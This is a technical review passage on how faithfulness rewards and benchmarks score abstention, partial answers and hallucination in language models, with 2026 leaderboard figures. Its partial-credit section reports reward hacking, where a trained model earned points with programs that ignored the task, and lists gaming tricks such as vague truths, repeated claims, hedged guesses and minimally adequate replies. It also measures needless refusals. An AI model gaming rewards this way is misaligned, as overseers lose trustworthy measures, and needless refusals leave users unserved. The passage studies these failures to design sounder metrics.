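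A smaller area under the risk–coverage curve means fewer errors at the same coverage. Selective Abstraction makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. Compared with deletion, it reduced this area by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on a second set of long answers, across five models. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where the area fell from 11.64 to 7.49. Asking the model to revise each doubtful claim worked nearly as well, with Selective Abstraction ahead by an average of 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on the second set.

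The method can't correct a false claim that the model is confident about. Its information measure also doesn't account for what the user asked, so the architect's birthplace could count for more than the opening hours. Using the measure as a training reward would require adding a test of relevance and querying a database for each claim.

Both approaches can come with a guarantee. Goren and colleagues use sample questions to choose a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the share of wrong claims in new answers from exceeding a target by more than a small margin. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed an earlier guarantee for deleting claims, which applies to whole answers. They check every claim in the model's answers to a set of sample questions. For each answer, they find the lowest confidence threshold at and above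 which all the remaining claims are right. With n answers and a maximum error rate of α, they sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 50 answers and a maximum error rate of 20%, that is the 41st lowest threshold.

After the software removes all claims below this threshold, a new answer has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim, provided the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. On biographies written by GPT-4, this raised the share of answers without a false claim from roughly a quarter to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims.

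The guarantee always holds because an empty answer contains no false claims, and Mohri and Hashimoto warn that answers may become uninformative or empty. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how often this happens. It applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, with these results:

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
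|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 88.5% |

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a filtering method that met its 95% target because 79% of the answers were empty and counted as successes. Only 88.5% of the non-empty answers had full support. The paper therefore proposes also reporting how many answers are non-empty and whether they still contain enough to answer the question. It also found that the filtering was not robust when the questions changed or the passages contained distracting material.

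Deleting claims can also break an argument, because later steps may depend on the missing ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the claims it keeps are both factual and coherent as a set. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), another variant, rewrites uncertain claims as less specific ones, as Selective Abstraction does.

### How models can exploit partial credit

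Partial credit is easy to exploit if a model can earn it without making progress. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen 3 4B to write programs and gave 0.2 points to a program that ran without errors but produced the wrong output. The model learned to collect these points, often by announcing a "draft" and writing a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

Partial answers allow similar shortcuts:

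| Shortcut | Example | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Vague truths | "The museum has ticket prices." | No credit for what the question already implies |
| Splitting or repeating claims | "Tickets cost €12. Entry is not free. Visitors pay €12." | One credit for each part of the question |
| Hedged guesses | "I'm not sure, but there is probably a ramp." | The same penalty as for an unhedged claim |

*Core* (2024) identifies vague truths and repeated facts as the two main tricks for raising the supported share, and recommends counting only informative, unique claims. Vague truths can also do well under a rule that prefers any correct answer to an abstention, and an abstention to a wrong answer. When Ellinger and Groh compared answers under this rule, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against all four models, before and after training.

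Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom the question is about, such as "Earth" for "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" This test doesn't catch every easy guess, since a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name and often be right. A faithfulness reward offers some protection, because the passages must support even a vague claim.

Penalties can also encourage vagueness. *StepGap* (2026), which rewards the individual steps of a multi-step answer, gives a step 0.05 points when its checker detects a contradiction. It argues that penalising every detected contradiction would teach the model to hide contradictions behind vaguer claims that the checker is less likely to reject. A model might produce contradictions to earn these points, although a step without any problem earns four times as much.

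To prevent repetition, He and colleagues count each supplied claim only once when they calculate recall, and Goren and colleagues remove duplicates before they add up the information. Giving one credit per part has the same effect. Penalties shouldn't have the same limit, because if a part could lose λ only once, the model could add more invented claims to it without further penalty.

A hedged guess carries no penalty if the grader treats it as withholding. In Mohammadi's pilot, a hedged claim still counts as a claim. Under that rule, with λ = 3, the guess about a ramp would lose 1.80 points on average, the same as a confident statement. A model can express doubt by stating a confidence level, which a proper scoring rule can reward.

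A model can also hedge by listing alternatives, as in "it opened in 1958 or 1961". Ellinger and Groh don't evaluate such answers, but their credit formula could be applied to them. Two possible years leave two years of uncertainty, so a list that includes the right year would score 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the right year alone. Each further alternative would lower the score.

### Partly right reasoning and unfinished searches

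A wrong answer can contain correct steps. Suppose a visitor asks what a museum charges for two adults and a child. The assistant finds the right adult price but takes the child price from a page about another museum. Ordinary GRPO gives the whole reply a negative advantage, so it also discourages the step that found the adult price.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to check whether each reasoning step uses only the evidence needed for the question. The update reinforces only the steps that pass when an answer has a positive advantage, and discourages only the steps that fail when the advantage is negative. It would therefore neither reinforce nor discourage the step about the adult price. The verifier checks which evidence a step uses, so an arithmetic mistake based on the right prices could also escape the penalty.

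The reward for the final answer depends on the starting model. If that model is right with frequency x₀ and wrong with frequency y₀, a right answer earns y₀, a wrong one loses x₀, and a needless refusal earns 0. This amounts to an error penalty of λ = x₀ ÷ y₀. On the MuSiQue test set, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B was right 54.1% of the time and wrong 32.8% of the time, which would give λ = 1.65 and a confidence threshold for answering of 0.62. Qwen2.5-7B was right 59.2% of the time and wrong 16.3% of the time, so its threshold would be 0.78. The threshold is therefore higher for a more accurate starting model.

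Gui and colleagues trained on MuSiQue and tested on three sets of multi-step questions, some of them unanswerable. The table shows the average percentages of right and wrong responses, counting a correct refusal as right.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 30.4 | 67.8 / 16.2 |
| GRPO for correctness | 80.7 / 16.1 | 82.8 / 14.4 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 / 13.1 | 82.2 / 9.3 |
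| FaithRL | 84.3 / 9.8 | 82.4 / 7.3 |

For Qwen, both parts of the method were necessary. The share of correct responses fell to 79.8% with only the new reward for final answers, and to 77.8% with only the step-by-step credit. During training, the share of Qwen's reasoning steps that used the right evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% with FaithRL but barely changed with GRPO or TruthRL. The main obstacle to using FaithRL elsewhere is that each training question needs a label for the evidence it requires.

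An assistant that can search several times also has to decide whether its current answer is good enough. In *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) made two search agents answer after every search. They call each intermediate answer a "partial answer", whether or not it covers the whole question. They measure its quality by its word overlap with the reference answer, and the usefulness of a search by the change in quality it brings. Most searches did not change the quality, and the useful ones tended to come early.

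Tian and colleagues then trained models to predict both values without seeing the reference. For one agent, Search-R1, the predictions' best correlation with the actual values was 0.44 for quality and 0.32 for usefulness. Such weak predictions would make a poor reward, since even 0.44 explains only about a fifth of the variation. They still helped the agent decide when to stop searching, which reduced its searches per question from 3.21 to 2.86 while keeping 97.6% of its answer quality.

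Such a prediction could help the museum's assistant decide whether to search again for wheelchair access once it has the hours and price. That decision depends on how useful the next search would be, which is harder to predict than the quality of the current answer. The assistant would also need a score for each part instead of word overlap, which can't distinguish a reply that leaves out the price from one that gives it vaguely.

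## How do benchmarks score abstention, and how do current models do?

Developers who train a model to answer, decline or answer in part usually check the result on public benchmarks. These benchmarks score declined questions differently, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite order.

### Four ways to count a declined question

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions that have a single agreed answer. A grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions attempted. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it simplifies to

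F = 2C ÷ (N + A)

This is the formula for F1@K with the number of questions in place of K, so it encourages guessing in the same way. A model with an F-score of 0.40 gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right.

CRAG, which Meta released in 2024, tests question answering with retrieved web pages. Its human graders give 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one. Apart from the half point, this scoring uses an error penalty of 1, as TruthRL's reward does.

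AA-Omniscience comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and tests what models know without any documents or tools. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. It doesn't say how much an error costs. A grading model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the score is

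net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Partially correct answers count only in the denominator. In one example, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and a reply of "25" is partially correct and earns 0, the same as "I'm not certain". A rounded answer can also be wrong, so a model that maximises this score gains nothing by rounding instead of abstaining.

AbstentionBench (2025) focuses on questions that a model should not answer directly, such as those that have no known answer, lack necessary details or rest on a false premise. Its main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstains has perfect recall, so precision, the share of abstentions that fall on these questions, also matters.

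Suppose a cautious and a bold model each answer 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, with these results:

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| Bold | 65 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 70 |

The next table applies each rule to these counts. It assumes that SimpleQA's grader treats an incomplete answer as not attempted if it doesn't contradict the reference answer, and that CRAG's graders give an incomplete answer half a point.

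| Measure | Formula | Cautious | Bold | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all | 50.0 | 65.0 | Bold |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2 × right ÷ (all + right + wrong) | 64.5 | 68.4 | Bold |
| CRAG score | (right + ½ partly right − wrong) ÷ all | 47.5 | 42.5 | Cautious |
| AA-Omniscience net score | (right − wrong) ÷ all | 45.0 | 40.0 | Cautious |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (lower is better) | wrong ÷ all that are not fully right | 10.0 | 71.4 | Cautious |
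| Abstention recall | unanswerable declined ÷ unanswerable | 85.0 | 70.0 | Cautious |
| Abstention F1 | 2 × unanswerable declined ÷ (unanswerable + all declined) | 75.6 | 80.0 | Bold |

The bold model gives 15 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones than the cautious model, so it scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.75. The last two rows rank the models differently because only the F1 score penalizes the cautious model for its 40 needless refusals.

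In its best-known result, AbstentionBench reported in mid-2025 that training models to reason had made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. This fits the experiments in which a reward for correctness alone removed abstention. But the models it tested are now well over a year old, and the finding concerns how developers trained them, so it doesn't show that a reasoning model has to guess.

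### Results from late 2026

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. These results are now out of date.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1. According to its methodology notes, the new set has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

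The table shows leading models as they stood on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026. It reports net score, accuracy and hallucination rate, where the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right. Any two of these determine the third:

accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate)

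The remaining figures follow from this formula. The ranges come from the fact that a model outside the top three on a measure can't have beaten the third-placed one.

| Model and effort setting | Net score | Right, of all | Wrong, of all | Declined or partly right, of all | Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
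| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 54–66% | 6–18% | 16–39% | 14–53% | 11–21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 46 | at most 48% | 2–4% | at least 50% | 4% | at least 4% |

No OpenAI model was in the top three on any of the three measures. With 3,000 questions, the net score has a sampling error of about ±2 points for Carbon and ±3 for Fable 5.1. Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 is probably real, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could be due to chance.

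Carbon resembles the cautious model and Fable 5.1 the bold one. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. It would rank above Carbon if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Carbon's behaviour is clearly preferable for a museum assistant that answers questions about wheelchair access, but someone who checks every answer might get more from Fable 5.1.

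None of the three headline measures separates abstentions from partly correct answers, but earlier figures allow an estimate for Fable 5.1. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model attempted 93.4% of questions and answered 67.2% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These figures imply that 23.8% of its answers were wrong, 2.4% were partly right and 6.6% were declined. Its predecessor, Fable 5, got 65.4% right and 22.0% wrong. Fable 5.1's shares of right and wrong answers were therefore both 1.8 points higher, which left the two models with the same net score. With any error penalty above 1, Fable 5 would have scored higher.

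The Claude results also include some answers from another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June with a "fallback" that sends questions flagged by safety filters to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across its main set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. The leaderboard labels Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "Default Fallback". Without a fallback, a safety refusal would probably have looked like the model abstaining because it didn't know the answer.

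### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It can be much lower than the share of the model's answers that are wrong, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. At the 2025 launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%. But it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or about 22% of all questions. More than half of its full answers were therefore wrong.

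A small model can also do very well on this metric. On one version of the older leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. To reach that rate, a model must decline or give a partly right answer on 99% of the questions it can't answer correctly. That behaviour is useful, but a buyer can't tell from the rate how many questions the model can answer.

The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%. If it then learns to answer 20 of the declined questions correctly and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 10 ÷ (10 + 20), or 33%.

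This affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points to it: 10 times the accuracy, plus 5 times 1 minus the hallucination rate. For this sum, answering a question instead of declining it has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above

1 ÷ (3 − 2 × accuracy − hallucination rate)

For the cautious model in the earlier example, this threshold is 0.53. For the bold one it is slightly above 1, so even an answer that is certain to be right would lower its score. Fable 5.1's threshold is also close to 1. If it gives 680 right answers, 220 wrong answers and 100 other replies in a thousand, it scores 8.36 points, and turning ten abstentions into right answers would lower that to 8.35. This matters little for weighting a leaderboard, but it would make the score a poor training reward. A fixed error penalty doesn't have this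 problem, because a right answer always adds the same amount.

### Checking first that the reply answers the request

The scoring rules described so far require a known answer. Benchmarks for long replies based on a supplied document must stop a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding does this in two stages. Several judge models first decide whether each reply adequately addresses the request, and a reply that doesn't is disqualified, however accurate it is. The judges then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining replies. The score is the share of replies that pass both stages, averaged over the judges.

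In the original results from late 2024, disqualification lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and slightly changed the ranking. The small drop shows that few of the models' replies were evasive enough to fail the first stage. The check could matter more in training, where a model can learn whatever evasive reply the second stage accepts. Version 2, from December 2025, mainly introduced stronger judge models.

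The first stage sets a minimum but doesn't reward anything above it, and the second favours short replies, as all-or-nothing rewards do. For the museum visitor, the reply with hours and price has the highest expected score only if the judges disqualify a reply that gives the hours alone. A model can therefore raise its expected score by giving the least informative reply that the judges consider adequate.

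Newer tests of work with documents, which Artificial Analysis runs alongside its own, set a higher minimum:

- Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 covers legal work. A panel of three judges grades each piece of work against a rubric and checks it against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.
- MLCR-AA asks questions about long medical records. An answer must be complete, and no claim in it may contradict the record.
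- GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with 1,275 criteria in all. An attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. In October 2026, the best model, Muse Wonder Full, managed this in 33% of attempts.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion hides partial success. A GDP.pdf task has about 13 criteria on average, so a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would still fail about two tasks in three. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the average share of criteria met, which would show whether a model had learned to give useful partial answers. GDP.pdf could also miss an invented claim that no criterion covers, because its judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document.

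### Separating abstentions by what the search found

An overall abstention rate mixes justified refusals, after a failed search, with needless ones. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, built a statistical model that keeps these cases apart. It estimates five probabilities:

- that the search finds all the passages needed
- that the model abstains after a failed search
- that it abstains after a successful one
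- that an answer is right after a failed search
- that an answer is right after a successful one

From these they calculate "policy adherence", the share of questions on which the model did what its designers wanted, which was to decline if the search failed and answer correctly if it succeeded. The statistical model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and can use questions that are missing some labels.

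They tested three language models with three search methods on three datasets, using 10,000 questions from each dataset. These are the results on Natural Questions with one of the search methods, which found the needed passage 34.7% of the time:

| Model | Right answers | Declined overall | Declined after failed search | Declined after successful search | Policy adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
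| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 25.6% | 38.2% | 2.1% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 35.5% | 51.3% | 6.0% | 49.6% |

The three models have the same accuracy. But Apertus answered nearly every question and was wrong on 73% of them, while Qwen was wrong on 40%. Almost all of Qwen's extra abstentions were on questions where the search had failed.

An error penalty would also have separated these three, because their numbers of wrong answers differ so much. Splitting abstentions by search result adds the most information when the overall abstention rates are the same. Gemma declined 22% of questions on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with keyword search, and also 22% on HotpotQA with a combined search method. The search failed for 54% of the FEVER questions and 79% of the HotpotQA ones. After a failed search, Gemma declined 39% of the FEVER questions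 but only 27% of the HotpotQA ones.

Changing the search method can also change how the model behaves. On FEVER, moving from the search method in the table to the combined one raised the share of successful searches from 60% to 66%, and Gemma's right answers from 78% to 86%. But Gemma declined after 24% of failed searches, down from 42%, and policy adherence fell from 74% to 70%. A museum that improved its search and looked only at right answers would miss that its assistant had become more likely to answer without support.

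Policy adherence is an imperfect target for a faithfulness reward. The study counts a search as successful only if it finds every passage that annotators marked as relevant, so some searches counted as failures may have found the answer in other passages. It detects abstention by matching a fixed phrase, which works only because its prompts ask for that phrase. It also has no category for partial answers. The museum visitor's search would count as failed because it found nothing on wheelchair access, and the reply that gives the hours and price would count as a violation. Scoring each part of the question separately, with its own search result, would fix this.

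The study also shows where to spend a limited labelling budget. A label for whether the search succeeded is enough to determine policy adherence in three of four cases:

| Search | Model's decision | Did it follow the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Declined | Yes |
| Failed | Answered | No |
| Succeeded | Declined | No |
| Succeeded | Answered | Only if the answer is right |

On HotpotQA, labelling only the search result gave 66% of the information about Qwen's adherence that labelling both the search result and the answer would have given, while labelling only the answer gave 29%. For Apertus, the figures were 58% and 41%.

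Labels from a judge model added little precision. Adding 5,000 questions labelled by GPT-4o mini to 200 fully labelled ones narrowed the 95% interval for Apertus's adherence from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points. The judge accepted between 32% and 43% of the answers that the study counted as wrong. Some of those answers may have been correct, because the study required an exact match, including articles and capital letters. But even a stronger judge would need checking against human labels before anyone relied on it.

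### A minimum report for a trained model

A single score can't show whether a faithfulness reward made a model more careful or merely less helpful. The measures below are a reasonable minimum, given the failures that training has produced. Developers should take each one before and after training, on the same questions.

| Measure | What to report | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on answerable questions | Share declined when the sources contain the answer | Needless refusals |
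| Abstention on unanswerable questions | Share declined when they don't | Invented answers |
| Selective risk | Error rate among the answers given, at 50%, 70% and 90% coverage | Fewer errors only because of fewer answers |
| Claims per answer | Supported and unsupported claims, as separate counts | A higher supported share that comes from leaving things out |
| Length | Average words per answer, without refusals | Terse answers |
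| Copying | Share of the text that matches the sources word for word | Pasted passages |
| Preference for the whole answer | Win rate against the untrained model, from at least two judges | Filler claims, vague or unhelpful answers |

Error rates need to be compared at several coverages (shares of questions answered) because training usually changes how many questions a model answers. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon fully answers about 63% of questions and gets 7% of those wrong, while Fable 5.1 fully answers about 90% and gets 24% of those wrong. If software withheld Fable 5.1's least confident answers until it also answered 63%, its error rate might be higher or lower than Carbon's. With results at only one coverage per model, we can't tell which is better at recognising its own mistakes.

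To draw the risk–coverage curve, a developer needs a confidence score for every answer, including those the model would otherwise withhold. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test of expert knowledge and reasoning, collects a confidence score with each answer, but its published results give only accuracy, which is one point on the curve. Another test from Artificial Analysis lets models decline to answer multiple-choice questions, which also gives only one point.

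Each of the two abstention rates needs enough questions to be measured precisely. If a model declines 10% of 500 answerable questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. With 100 questions it is about 6 points, so the test could miss a doubling of needless refusals from 5% to 10%. Partial answers and refusals on safety grounds should each have their own column. Graders differ on whether they count partial answers as right, wrong or declined. The report should also say how the grader treats hedged answers and refusals that make no claims.

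For the last measure, the judges should come from different developers. Artificial Analysis samples judges from three companies' models for AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, to reduce bias towards any one model family. In Mohammadi's pilot, changing the judge removed Haiku's lead over Llama. Reporting each judge's win rate as well as the average lets readers see such disagreements.
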